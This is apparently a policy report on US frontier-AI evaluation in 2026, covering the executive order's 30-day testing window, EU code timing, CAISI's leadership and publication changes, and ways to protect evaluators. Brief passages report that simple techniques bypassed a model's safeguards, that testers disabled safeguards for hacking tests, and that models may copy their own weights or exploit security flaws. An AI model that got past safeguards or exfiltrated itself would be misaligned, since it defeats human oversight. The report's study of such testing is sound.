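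Trump called off the signing hours beforehand. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and he did not want to get in the way of that lead. The night before, his former AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly told him that companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow innovation and help China, and that a voluntary system might become mandatory. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also opposed the draft and OpenAI supported it, according to a Politico report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026).

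Officials also disagreed. LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* describes a camp around Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that wanted tighter restrictions on frontier models, while Susie Wiles and Scott Bessent wanted developers to give the government a first look voluntarily. Sacks obtained the shorter window and kept the scheme voluntary when others pushed to make it mandatory, according to a source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

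Sean Cooksey of the lobbying firm BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter window a "minor win" for technology companies and thought the order was otherwise substantially the same as the drafts.

### What testers can do in 14, 30 and 90 days

Outside evaluators with one to three weeks of access can often find only obvious weaknesses, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). They can run public benchmarks and try basic attacks, but they usually lack the time to design new tests, build the software a model needs for long tasks, or rerun a test that failed. With 20 business days or more, they can write tests for the particular model, fix faults and repeat runs until the results are statistically reliable. More time also reduces false alarms, which helps the developer.

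Thirty calendar days contain about 21 business days, so a developer that grants the full window just meets the European standard of 20. The table also shows how many of UK AISI's testing tiers would fit in each proposed window, and what share of evaluations a team would finish in it. The second figure uses the earlier queue example, in which a new model arrives every four weeks on average.

| Window | Business days | UK AISI tiers that fit | Finished by a team that needs 3 weeks per model | Finished by a team that needs 1.5 weeks |
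|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 10 | Light | 15% | 57% |
| 30 days | About 21 | Light and standard | 30% | 83% |
| 90 days | About 64 | All, probably with time to retest a repair | 66% | Over 99% |

In this example, doubling the team's speed helps more than tripling the window. The faster team finishes 83 percent of its evaluations within 30 days, while the slower team finishes only 66 percent in 90. Funding for testers would therefore have been a good substitute for the 60 days the White House gave up, but the order provides none.

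But speed cannot fully replace a long window. One of GPT-4's testers said that some dangerous abilities became apparent only after two months, which is too late for a 30-day window however many testers there are.

The objection about China also gets stronger as the window gets longer. Suppose a rival's models improve at the rate UK AISI measured for hacking, with the length of the tasks they can complete doubling every 4.7 months. During a 14-day launch delay, that length would grow by about 7 percent. It would grow by about 16 percent in 30 days and 55 percent in 90.

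These figures exaggerate the loss. The delay costs the developer sales and keeps the model from customers, but the developer can work on its next model while the government tests the finished one. Tech Times also notes that federal testing could run alongside the company's own checks, in which case the launch might not be delayed at all. Sacks's argument was reasonable against a routine 90-day wait, but it is much weaker against a 30-day maximum.

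### A framework that nobody outside can read

The agencies met their August 1 deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the benchmark and its thresholds are classified. The framework is unclassified, but the White House declined to disclose its contents. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, and the administration invited industry partners to a meeting on August 4, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

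The White House had not published the framework by September 10 and does not appear to have done so since. CBS News reported that day that companies had no duty to disclose their participation or test results. OpenAI said it had submitted GPT-6 Astra.

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret, but an attacker would learn very little from the framework's deadlines or its procedure for late results. While the deadlines and procedure stay private, outsiders cannot check whether the government had a model for 30 days or three.

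The order also covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. The Congressional Research Service warns that coverage could have gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or the review is too short to identify the risks.

### Timing rules in Europe and in Congress

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to meet binding duties under the AI Act. Most of the deadlines below come from the code's safety chapter, as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The notification deadline comes from Article 52 of the Act.

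| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Developer notifies the Commission that a model belongs to the most capable class | Within two weeks of meeting the criterion, or of knowing that it will |
| Developer approves its safety framework | Within four weeks of notification, and at least two weeks before launch |
| Developer gives the AI Office the framework | Within five business days of approval |
| Developer completes a full risk assessment | Before launch |
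| Developer gives the AI Office its report on the model | By launch, or up to 15 business days later |

The AI Office should therefore have the safety framework at least a week before a launch, but the framework is only a general plan. The new model's test results come separately, in the model report. A developer can deliver that report up to three weeks late if the office believes the developer is acting in good faith and the developer quickly sends an interim version explaining why it judged the risks acceptable.

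The code does more to make developers do the work early than to let a regulator check it. It requires outside evaluators for most new models that are not similar to one already assessed. If a developer searches early and still cannot find a qualified evaluator, it may go ahead without one, but must account for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

In the United States, the Congressional Research Service cites the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 as a bill that would require evaluation of certain models before deployment. Its title indicates that it concerns civil rights, so it would not substitute for a rule on hacking or weapons. The FRONTIER Act would add outside assessors but would not require developers to hold a launch until those assessors had finished.

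### Notice during training

Evaluators could prepare earlier if developers had to announce a model while still training it. Suppose testers need two weeks to prepare and four weeks to test, and the developer then needs a week for repairs before a week of retesting. The evaluator would have to hear about the model eight weeks before launch and receive it six weeks before. The order's 30-day window is long enough for the initial tests but not for the repairs and retesting as well.

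Computing power is a convenient trigger because developers plan it in advance. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is presumed to belong to the most capable class. But the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter wrote its rules for only about 5 to 15 companies, and they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. An evaluator with hundreds of notices would struggle to find the important ones, so the threshold has to rise as models grow.

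The code also uses signs of ability to decide when to test. Developers run light, automated tests at points they choose during a model's development, such as after a certain amount of training or when the model gets access to new tools. If the results are worrying, they test more thoroughly. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their models has reached. An evaluator with that forecast could start writing harder tests months ahead.

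A notice can give only a likely date, an approximate size and the abilities the company expects to improve, which would help answer developers who may object that it reveals their commercial plans. It delays nothing, and the code allows developers to change their plans. Early notice is probably the easiest improvement to make, though it only helps an evaluator that has staff to assign.

### Tests on unfinished versions

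A developer can also share partly trained versions of a model. Evaluators can then work out how to get the model's best performance and find faults in their own tests while the developer finishes the model.

The main weakness of testing early is that the model may change a great deal before release, as Claude Opus 4 did after Apollo Research tested it. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this problem for any long testing period. Evaluators can deal with it by doing the slow work on the early version and repeating the most important tests on the final one.

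They would need a rule for deciding which early results still hold. The EU code has one that they could borrow. It treats a new model as "similarly safe" to an assessed model if several conditions hold:

- It scores no higher on light benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially raise the risk.
- It creates no materially different way for the harm to happen.
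- It has no known difference in its abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

A final version that meets these conditions would need only a short check, and one that scores clearly higher would need the full tests again. Light benchmarks can miss a change in behaviour, so evaluators should also repeat their tests for deception and sabotage.

Early sharing increases the risk of leaks. Charnock and colleagues explain that a tester who can see the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word may be able to work out its size and parts of its design. An evaluator that works with several companies might also accidentally carry one company's methods to another.

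The paper considers leaks unlikely and recommends precautions that other industries use, such as temporary accounts, records of everything testers do, and secure rooms for the most sensitive documents. The weights can stay on the developer's servers. These precautions should be enough for most private evaluators. A government center that holds details of several rivals' unreleased models is a more attractive target for spies, and experience from ordinary audits is a weaker guide to how safe it would be.

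### Staged release

Staged release, which the EU code lists as a safeguard, gives testers more time while few people can misuse the model. A developer can begin with vetted users, keep the weights private at first, and add more users as monitoring results come in. Executive Order 14409 has a similar sequence, with access going first to the government and then to trusted partners.

The extra time helps only if someone tests the model during the early stage and the results affect whether the next stage begins. For GPT-5.6, the government and OpenAI used the preview for further tests, but the order does not require such tests during a preview or set conditions for ending one.

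The government could also use its choice of partners against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, as saying that government involvement could "open the door to potential weaponization" against such companies. The administration's dispute with Anthropic makes his concern hard to dismiss.

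The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform. A hospital or power company could then see whether it qualified, and officials would find it harder to exclude one for political reasons. Everyone else would still wait just as long, so a preview also needs an end date.

### Tests before internal use

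The EU code's definition of "use" includes a developer's own use of its model, so developers that sign the code commit to using a model internally only if they judge the risks acceptable. But the code requires them to complete the full assessment only before they put the model on the market, so they can start using it internally after much lighter tests.

American guidance also leaves the decision to the company. On October 16, 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for training and testing AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies advise companies to assess the risks before starting a training run, an evaluation or a deployment, and to begin only when their leaders are satisfied. The agencies also advise companies to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the companies' security settings. CNA reports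 that the signatories of the White House accord agreed to announce by December 31 how they would set up controls to keep models from entering systems in unexpected ways.

Most evaluations now happen at public launch. An outside test before internal use could catch sabotage or theft of the weights earlier. It would also burden the developer more than any other option, because engineers try new versions constantly and a 30-day wait for each would slow the research itself. The argument about losing ground to China is therefore much stronger here than for a test at public launch.

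A narrower rule would avoid most of that burden. The company could run automated tests on every new version and restrict what it can access, and bring in outside evaluators only when a version seemed to reach a new capability tier or was about to work on sensitive systems. Evaluators placed inside the company, as Apollo proposes, could start immediately.

### When the tests are unfinished

Executive Order 14409 has no rule for a model whose tests are still running when the 30 days end, so the developer can release it anyway. Anthropic launched Fable 5 while UK AISI was still testing it.

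The opposite rule, under which no model could launch until the evaluator had finished, would in effect be a licensing system, because a slow or hostile agency could block a product indefinitely. Developers would also rightly complain if their launches had to wait because the government had hired too few testers.

A limited extension would be a reasonable compromise. If the evaluator named a specific danger it had not finished examining, it could ask for up to 15 more business days, the same allowance the EU code gives developers for a late report. Trusted partners could use the model in the meantime. When the extension ended, the developer could launch, and the evaluator would publish a list of the tests it had not completed, without details that would help an attacker.

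An evaluator might start asking for extensions routinely, much as the FDA could meet its drug-review deadlines by sending companies a list of problems. Publishing how often it asked and what it found in the extra time would discourage this. Under the present order, the arrangement would need the developer's agreement, and only Congress could make it binding on every company.

The rule should be stricter for models with downloadable weights, because nobody can recall the weights once they are published. A developer whose tests were incomplete could offer the model through its own servers and publish the weights later. Customers would get most of the benefit on time, although researchers and companies that need their own copy would have to wait.

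### Power to withdraw a model later

Launching a closed model before every test is complete is less dangerous if it can be withdrawn quickly. The EU code requires a developer that no longer considers a model's risks acceptable to take the steps needed to make them acceptable, which may mean restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

That decision depends on hearing about problems quickly. A developer that signs the code must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model was involved. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights out of secure storage. It is 10 days for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The code also gives outside evaluators free access to many released models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. Developers normally cannot block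 publication of the findings for more than 30 business days.

After the Fable 5 shutdown, a company that fears a sudden order to withdraw its model may seek approval before launch, which would turn the withdrawal power into an informal licensing system. A law could reduce that fear by listing the grounds for withdrawal, requiring the government to give its evidence, and allowing a fast appeal. It could also let officials order a smaller step first, such as blocking one dangerous function or limiting the model to known users while the developer repairs it.

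## How have evaluation programmes been cut back under political pressure?

The US center is the clearest case. Between early 2025 and late 2026 it was renamed twice and had three directors, and for about five weeks in 2026 it was under instructions not to publish any assessments of AI models. The Trump administration narrowed the programme's scope, but the center kept its yearly appropriation and continued testing.

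### Six levers

A government can disable an evaluator without closing it, by changing any of six things:

- Money pays for computing power and outside experts as well as salaries. An evaluator that loses it may keep its office and its agreements but run only light, automated tests.
- Staff carry most of the skill. A hiring freeze can be enough, because specialists leave and nobody replaces them.
- A permanent leader has the standing to negotiate with developers and to defend an unwelcome result. An acting one usually has less, and often has another job to do.
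- The remit sets which dangers the evaluator may look for. If a government strikes biology off the list, the other tests continue and the programme still looks busy.
- Publication lets customers and other governments act on a finding. If the findings stay secret, outsiders also cannot check whether the developer fixed a flaw.
- The reporting line determines who sees a finding first and who can ask for changes to it.

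In the United States, Congress votes on funding every year, but an administration can change the other five without a vote and without the change showing in the budget.

### The first renaming

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of what was then the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025, a few weeks after President Trump took office. In a June presentation, NIST, the institute's parent body, listed acting heads for finance, legal affairs, safety, facilities, standards coordination and one of its laboratories (NIST, 2025). The presentation did not explain why these posts had acting heads, so it does not show how many people the administration had pushed out.

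That month Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The center's new remit was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those from hacking, biology and chemical weapons, and to examine foreign AI systems for hidden backdoors and "malign foreign influence".

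The word "demonstrable" could exclude dangers that nobody has yet shown in practice, such as a model that escapes its developer's control. But the remit gives examples, not a complete list, and CAISI did study how models misbehave, for instance in a research blog article on AI agents that cheat in evaluations.

The center's stated priorities changed more than its formal duties did. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting the secure deployment of American AI, and protecting it from adversaries. Only the work on secure deployment comes close to testing American models for dangers to the public.

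### April to August 2026

In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. The removal is well established, but accounts of the motive rest on unnamed sources. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story republished by Hindustan Times, reports that some officials thought the removal stemmed from the administration's feud with Anthropic. MeriTalk reports that Chris Fall, who had worked at the Energy Department in the first Trump administration, then took over.

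On May 5 the Commerce Department announced the testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Six days later the announcement page was gone, and its link soon led to the center's general website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Neither the department nor the White House explained the removal to Reuters. Unnamed people later told the Journal that White House officials had ordered it while they finished Executive Order 14409. Removing the page did not cancel the agreements, but it left companies and the public unsure whether the White House still supported the center's work.

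In June, around the time President Trump signed that order, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put the order into effect, according to the Journal's unnamed sources. The sources described the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing. Some officials resented this because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

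In her published reply to the Journal, the White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross's work but did not address the instruction. A national security memorandum that the White House published in the same period is evidence that is easier to check. Its section on AI threats names security officials but not CAISI.

Objections from Congress began that month. On June 30 Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let the center publish again "to the extent possible". His letter, in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), accepts that the NSA should have a large role. Budd argued that open findings help other researchers, and that businesses need to know about security flaws in Chinese models before adopting them.

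Fall resigned on July 20, after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed this on the record, and an unnamed Commerce official said his appointment had always been temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, who had been in his post for three weeks, also became acting head of the center. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. In early November, almost 16 weeks after Fall resigned, the permanent post was still vacant.

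On August 13 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick to explain by September 1 the changes of director, the deleted announcement and the halt to publication (Khanna, 2026). He cited press reports that the White House had forced out both Burns and Fall, although the Commerce Department described Fall's departure as a resignation.

Khanna's main complaint was that CAISI's recent assessments of Chinese models left out propaganda and censorship. The administration's own AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to test for both and to publish the results "as appropriate". NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), for example, summarizes the Chinese model's general capabilities, hacking capabilities and safeguards, but has no finding on censorship. Outsiders cannot tell whether the center has stopped running those tests or has run them and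 kept the results private.

### What the center still publishes

In November the Associated Press reported that the center had stopped publishing its research. That is too strong. NIST lists several documents that came out after the June instruction, and it added another in late November:

| Published in 2026 | Subject |
|---|---|
| July 17 | Assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai |
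| July 23 | Joint assessment with UK AISI of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot |
| September 17 | Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 |
| October | Practices for handling incidents while training and testing AI |
| November 24 | Draft guide to measuring uplift |

Uplift is the help a model gives a user beyond what that person could already do. The center is taking comments on its draft guide until February 22, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

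All three model assessments concern Chinese models, so the June 2026 instruction may still apply to American ones. But well before that instruction, the public could no longer see most of CAISI's work on American models. The last full assessments of American models on NIST's list appear to be the two that the American and British institutes produced together in late 2024, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In 2025 CAISI announced that it had helped OpenAI and Anthropic fix flaws, but left the details to the companies.

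The Kimi K3 report includes results for American models but doesn't name them, so readers can't tell which was the most dangerous. The testers switched off some of the American models' safeguards and set them to attack The Last Ones, a simulated company network with 32 steps. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, reached step 17 on average, and the "most cyber-capable" American models reached step 28.5, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

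These reports are still useful. The Kimi K3 assessment came out one week after the model's launch and four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the weights, so hospitals and banks had some warning. The September report rated GLM-5.3 the best open-weight model at hacking. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) cited that report 12 days later in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*. In their own tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, so a government assessment on the same subject is a valuable check.

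### The second renaming and the White House

On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). CAISI became CAISSI soon afterwards. The change was almost entirely cosmetic, since the duties on the center's website match those of June 2025 nearly word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

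A more important change came in October. The administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The article relays a report by the news site The Information, which cited an unnamed White House official. A senior Commerce official, also unnamed, said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the center.

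That would put the invitation in about April, the month Burns was removed. If the account is right, Cairncross was already helping to run the center when he told it in June to stop publishing, so the instruction came less from outside than it seemed.

The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, published on November 8, describes a looser arrangement. Two former officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff, said that staff at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts may describe the same change. Either way, the center formally remains part of NIST, and an informal arrangement leaves no public rule on which findings the White House sees first or what it may do with them.

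### Did anyone cut the money?

The center's $10 million appropriation stayed small but never fell. The administration also asked for a large increase for fiscal 2027, which suggests it did not want to deprive the programme of money.

The center's total resources may have shrunk anyway, because its federal technology loan covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026. Unless other money replaced the loan, the center lost about a third of its yearly funds when the new fiscal year began in October. That loss would come from the end of temporary funding rather than a political decision to cut.

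The White House's budget plan of May 2025 proposed cutting $325 million from NIST as a whole, but Congress still funded NIST's AI work for fiscal 2026, including the center. In July 2026 NIST also started a separate programme that tests AI models on hidden data, at first in image analysis (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). That programme does not replace tests for dangerous abilities, but its launch is hard to reconcile with a general retreat from AI evaluation.

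### Britain's narrower remit

The British government also changed its institute's name and remit in February 2025, with milder effects. It renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would focus on serious security risks, such as the use of AI to help with chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would also set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

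This also narrowed the institute's scope by removing social harms from its work. People who thought biased systems were the most urgent problem lost an official evaluator. But the institute kept the tests that matter most before a frontier model's release, and it later studied models that sabotage research or deceive people, so its "security" work was not limited to hackers and weapons.

UK AISI had stronger political support than the American center, but its yearly budget fell by about 9 percent after March 2026, from £66 million to £60 million. The government announced several years of budgets in advance, so managers could plan which work to drop. The American center kept its appropriation, but its staff could not predict who would lead it or what it could publish.

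The worst disruption to Britain's evaluation programme came from abroad. For 17 days, a White House request kept UK AISI from getting the new models it needed, although the institute still had its staff, money and remit.

### What a mid-cycle cut would destroy

No evaluator in these cases suddenly lost most of its funding during a round of tests, so the likely harm from such a cut has to be inferred from how evaluators work.

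Half-finished test sets would be among the first things lost if a programme were cut. DualChem, a chemistry test published in October 2026, has 600 questions chosen by experts and checked by reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge, according to FedScoop. It was the first test from a partnership that Scale AI and the center had announced about 20 months earlier, in February 2025. The partnership outlasted two changes of name and several changes of leader. If either side had lost its funding in the summer of 2026, most of the work would already have been paid for, but nobody could have used the unfinished test.

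Finished tests can also lose their value if nobody maintains them. Someone has to keep the questions private, as Scale does with the DualChem data, and write harder ones as models improve. After a year's pause, an evaluator may find that every new model passes its old tests.

Trained staff are harder to replace than equipment. They know which prompts draw out a model's best performance and how each company's safeguards work, and much of this is not written down. Their replacements may also need security clearances before starting on classified tests.

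Even a short stoppage takes a long time to make up. The team in the earlier example spends three weeks on each model and receives a new one every four weeks on average. If a funding gap stops work for 12 weeks, about three models arrive, which need nine weeks of testing. After the team restarts, new models still take up three weeks in four, leaving one for the backlog. Clearing it takes 9 ÷ 0.25 = 36 weeks, three times as long as the stoppage. In practice, an evaluator would probably skip some of the models it had missed.

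Developers may also lose trust. A company will hesitate to share an unreleased model and details of its defences if it does not know who will hold the information in six months. It may also worry that officials will use a finding to delay its product, a concern AI analysts raised with the Journal about the June executive order.

So far the companies seem to trust the center's staff more than the politics around them. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their agreements with the center through its first renaming. When the halt to publication threatened the center in June, OpenAI lobbied on its behalf and publicly called for it to have more money and duties.

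The least visible loss would be the ability to compare one generation of models with the next. The center puts models on a common scale of ability, using a method based on item response theory, a branch of statistics that also underlies many school exams. In its simplest form, each task has a difficulty d, each model has an ability a, and

odds of solving the task = 10^((a − d)/400)

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it. A model whose ability is 400 points above the task's difficulty has odds of 10 to 1, or about a 91 percent chance. Because the formula separates the model's ability from the task's difficulty, it can place models that took partly different tests on one scale, provided that the tests overlap enough.

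This scale allowed the center to report that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. A government can infer from such a comparison that after a hacking ability appears in a closed American model, it has perhaps four months before the ability appears in a model anyone can download.

The estimate becomes less precise with fewer tests. The center had to estimate Kimi K3's score from a single set of 41 tasks because of how the model was hosted, and the score had a wider margin of error than those of other models.

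A break in the series of evaluations could do lasting damage. If a new team writes new tests and the latest model solves 70 percent of them, the team has to run older models on the same tests to find out whether that is an improvement. It can do this for open-weight models if it has kept copies. For a closed model, it needs the developer to bring back the old version with its safeguards off, and the developer may have retired it.

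### The case for secrecy and closer control

The administration had a serious reason to limit publication. A detailed report on a model's hacking skills can help a hostile government choose which model to steal or misuse, and an account of how testers broke a safeguard can help others break it. The NSA also knows more about real attacks than a civilian office does and cannot share much of that knowledge publicly.

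These arguments support withholding methods and unrepaired flaws more than withholding every result. UK AISI publishes how often named American models break into its simulated networks, and Anthropic and OpenAI publish similar results in their system cards. If publishing those figures were seriously dangerous, the American center would do little to reduce the danger by withholding its own.

Testing also continued throughout. Transformer, citing two unnamed sources, described the center in July as "sidelined" but not under threat, while the Journal's sources had thought its future was in jeopardy. Later events fit Transformer's description better. CAISI ran additional tests on GPT-5.6 before the model's public release, and October's incident guidance draws on CAISI's experience of testing frontier models securely, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.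 The NSA and CISA helped write that guidance, so the center was still working with the security agencies.

Moving CAISI closer to the White House could even strengthen it. Senior political officials made the Fable 5 decision in June with little apparent input from the center. If its experts had worked near those officials, they might have explained how serious Amazon's finding was before the government shut the model down. The White House official who spoke to The Information attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, and some people told the Associated Press that it could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

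This arrangement puts the center's independence at risk. The White House wants American companies to lead in AI, and in October it put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of that effort. Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that officials could soften the center's findings to suit the industry, or keep decisions secret on security grounds. They offer no example of an altered finding, but outsiders would have almost no way to notice one because the center publishes no full assessments of American models.

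## What protects an evaluation programme from being cut?

Each of the usual protections blocks one or two of the ways governments can weaken an evaluator. For example, a law can stop a minister from closing a programme, but it cannot make a legislature fund it.

| Protection | What it mainly guards against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Founding statute | Closure or a narrower remit by executive decision | Congress provides no money |
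| Multi-year money | A sudden loss of funds | A hostile director leaves it unspent |
| Fixed-term director | Frequent changes of leadership | The president dismisses the director anyway |
| Duty to publish or report | Secrecy about findings | Reports come late or contain little |
| Home outside the executive | Pressure from the White House | The legislature makes the cut itself |
| Several evaluators | The harm a cut does, not the cut itself | One event disables all of them |

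### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment by law in 1972 to advise it on science and technology. Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, sat on its board and appointed its director for a six-year term. The president had no control over its leadership, staff or reports. By 1995 it had about 140 permanent staff and a budget of about $22 million (nearly $50 million in 2026 money). By then it had published some 750 studies, on subjects from acid rain to missile defence.

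Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994 after promising smaller government, and they wanted to begin with Congress's own spending. They argued that Congress's audit office, its research service and the National Academies could do the work of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). They also complained that OTA's studies often took more than a year and could arrive after Congress had voted. Some thought its reports leaned left, a complaint dating from its criticism of President Reagan's missile defence plans.

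The office's defenders, including some Republicans, replied that it cost about 1 percent of Congress's own budget, that no other body combined technical staff with supervision by both parties, and that one good study could save more than the office cost. The House narrowly voted to keep a smaller version, but the Senate did not, and the final bill provided money only for closing the office. It shut on September 29, 1995.

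Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it still exists in law but has no staff or money. Its old reports are available online, but the experts who wrote them left for other jobs. Congress's audit office began trial technology assessments in 2002 and set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019, 24 years after the closure. Several attempts to restore the original office's funding have failed.

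The office was well protected from the president, but the threat came from Congress. Its main customers were committee chairs, and the Democrats among them had just lost their posts. Few people outside Congress depended on its work enough to fight for it. Its slow reports also gave opponents an argument for cutting it, so an AI evaluator that delivers results after a model's launch may be risking its budget as well as its usefulness.

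### The Chemical Safety Board

The US Chemical Safety Board investigates explosions and toxic releases at industrial plants and recommends ways to prevent them. It cannot fine anyone or make rules. Congress created it by law in 1990, but it did not start work until 1998, more than seven years later.

The first Trump administration repeatedly proposed defunding the board, but Congress kept funding it. In 2025 the second Trump administration proposed closing the board, arguing that it duplicated the work of the environmental and workplace safety agencies. Congress funded it again for fiscal 2026 at about $14 million, close to the US AI center's recent resources.

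The board probably survived for three reasons. It has its own line in the federal budget, so the White House could not close it by moving money inside a larger agency. Chemical companies and trade unions both supported it, because its findings help prevent accidents and it has no power to punish. Explosions also happen in the districts of members of Congress from both parties. The AI center already has some industry support, since OpenAI lobbied for it in the summer of 2026, but it has no budget line of its own.

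The threats still harmed the board. From spring 2020 until early 2022 it had only one of its five members, and its unfinished investigations rose to about 20. A president who cannot persuade Congress to close a body can weaken it by leaving its top posts empty.

### Can Congress protect a director from dismissal?

The White House removed Collin Burns from the US center after four days. A fixed term would protect a director from such a removal only if the president needed a good reason to end the term early.

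On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that Congress cannot require the president to have cause before removing a member of the Federal Trade Commission. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had allowed such limits. Dozens of agencies have similar protections, which now appear legally vulnerable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of its "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI evaluator could not claim.

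The ruling may leave room for a body that only tests and reports. The Court said an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a law against private parties, for example by issuing binding rules, deciding cases or suing in federal court. The US center does none of these. Chief Justice Roberts acknowledged that some offices created by Congress may not have executive power, but Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that his examples were the federal courts and the Federal Reserve.

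The Court also did not decide whether Congress can still protect "inferior officers", officials who work under a department head, from removal. The center's director might count as one. Older decisions allowed some protection for such officers, so lawyers could defend a rule limiting the director's removal, but Congress could not rely on courts upholding it.

Under the Court's reasoning, Congress might be able to create an evaluator whose head is protected from dismissal or one with binding powers, but probably not one with both. If Congress gave the center power to block a launch, the center would be exercising executive power, and the president could almost certainly dismiss its head at will.

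Congress has other ways to make interference harder. It can require the Senate to confirm the director, which gives senators some influence over the choice. It can also put a board in charge and require a minimum number of members, or votes from both parties, before the board acts. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules could slow an agency or stop it from acting, and the Chemical Safety Board's empty seats are a reason to take that warning seriously.

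Requiring the president to give notice is a weaker option. The president must by law give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen without notice. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

An evaluator inside Congress would be safer from the president. The head of Congress's audit office serves for 15 years, and only Congress can remove that person. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, so such an evaluator could test models and publish the results but could not block a release. Congress could also end it by cutting its funding, as it did with the Office of Technology Assessment.

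### What the AI Security and Innovation Act would protect

No law established the US center. President Biden's 2023 order on AI lasted less than 15 months before President Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service. The center outlasted the order because the new administration chose to keep it.

The AI Security and Innovation Act would give it a legal basis. Members of the House introduced the bill on June 18, 2026, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), and the Science Committee approved it a week later. The vote was unanimous, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The text dated June 16, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), protects some parts of the programme much better than others:

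| Lever | What the bill provides |
|---|---|
| Money | Authorizes $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032 |
| Staff | Up to 15 technical experts outside the usual hiring and pay rules |
| Leadership | The Commerce Secretary appoints a director, with no fixed term or protection from dismissal |
| Remit | The center must evaluate both American frontier models and those of foreign adversaries |
| Publication | The director "may" publish evaluations, and Congress gets a yearly report |
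| Reporting line | The center stays in NIST, but the director can send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office |

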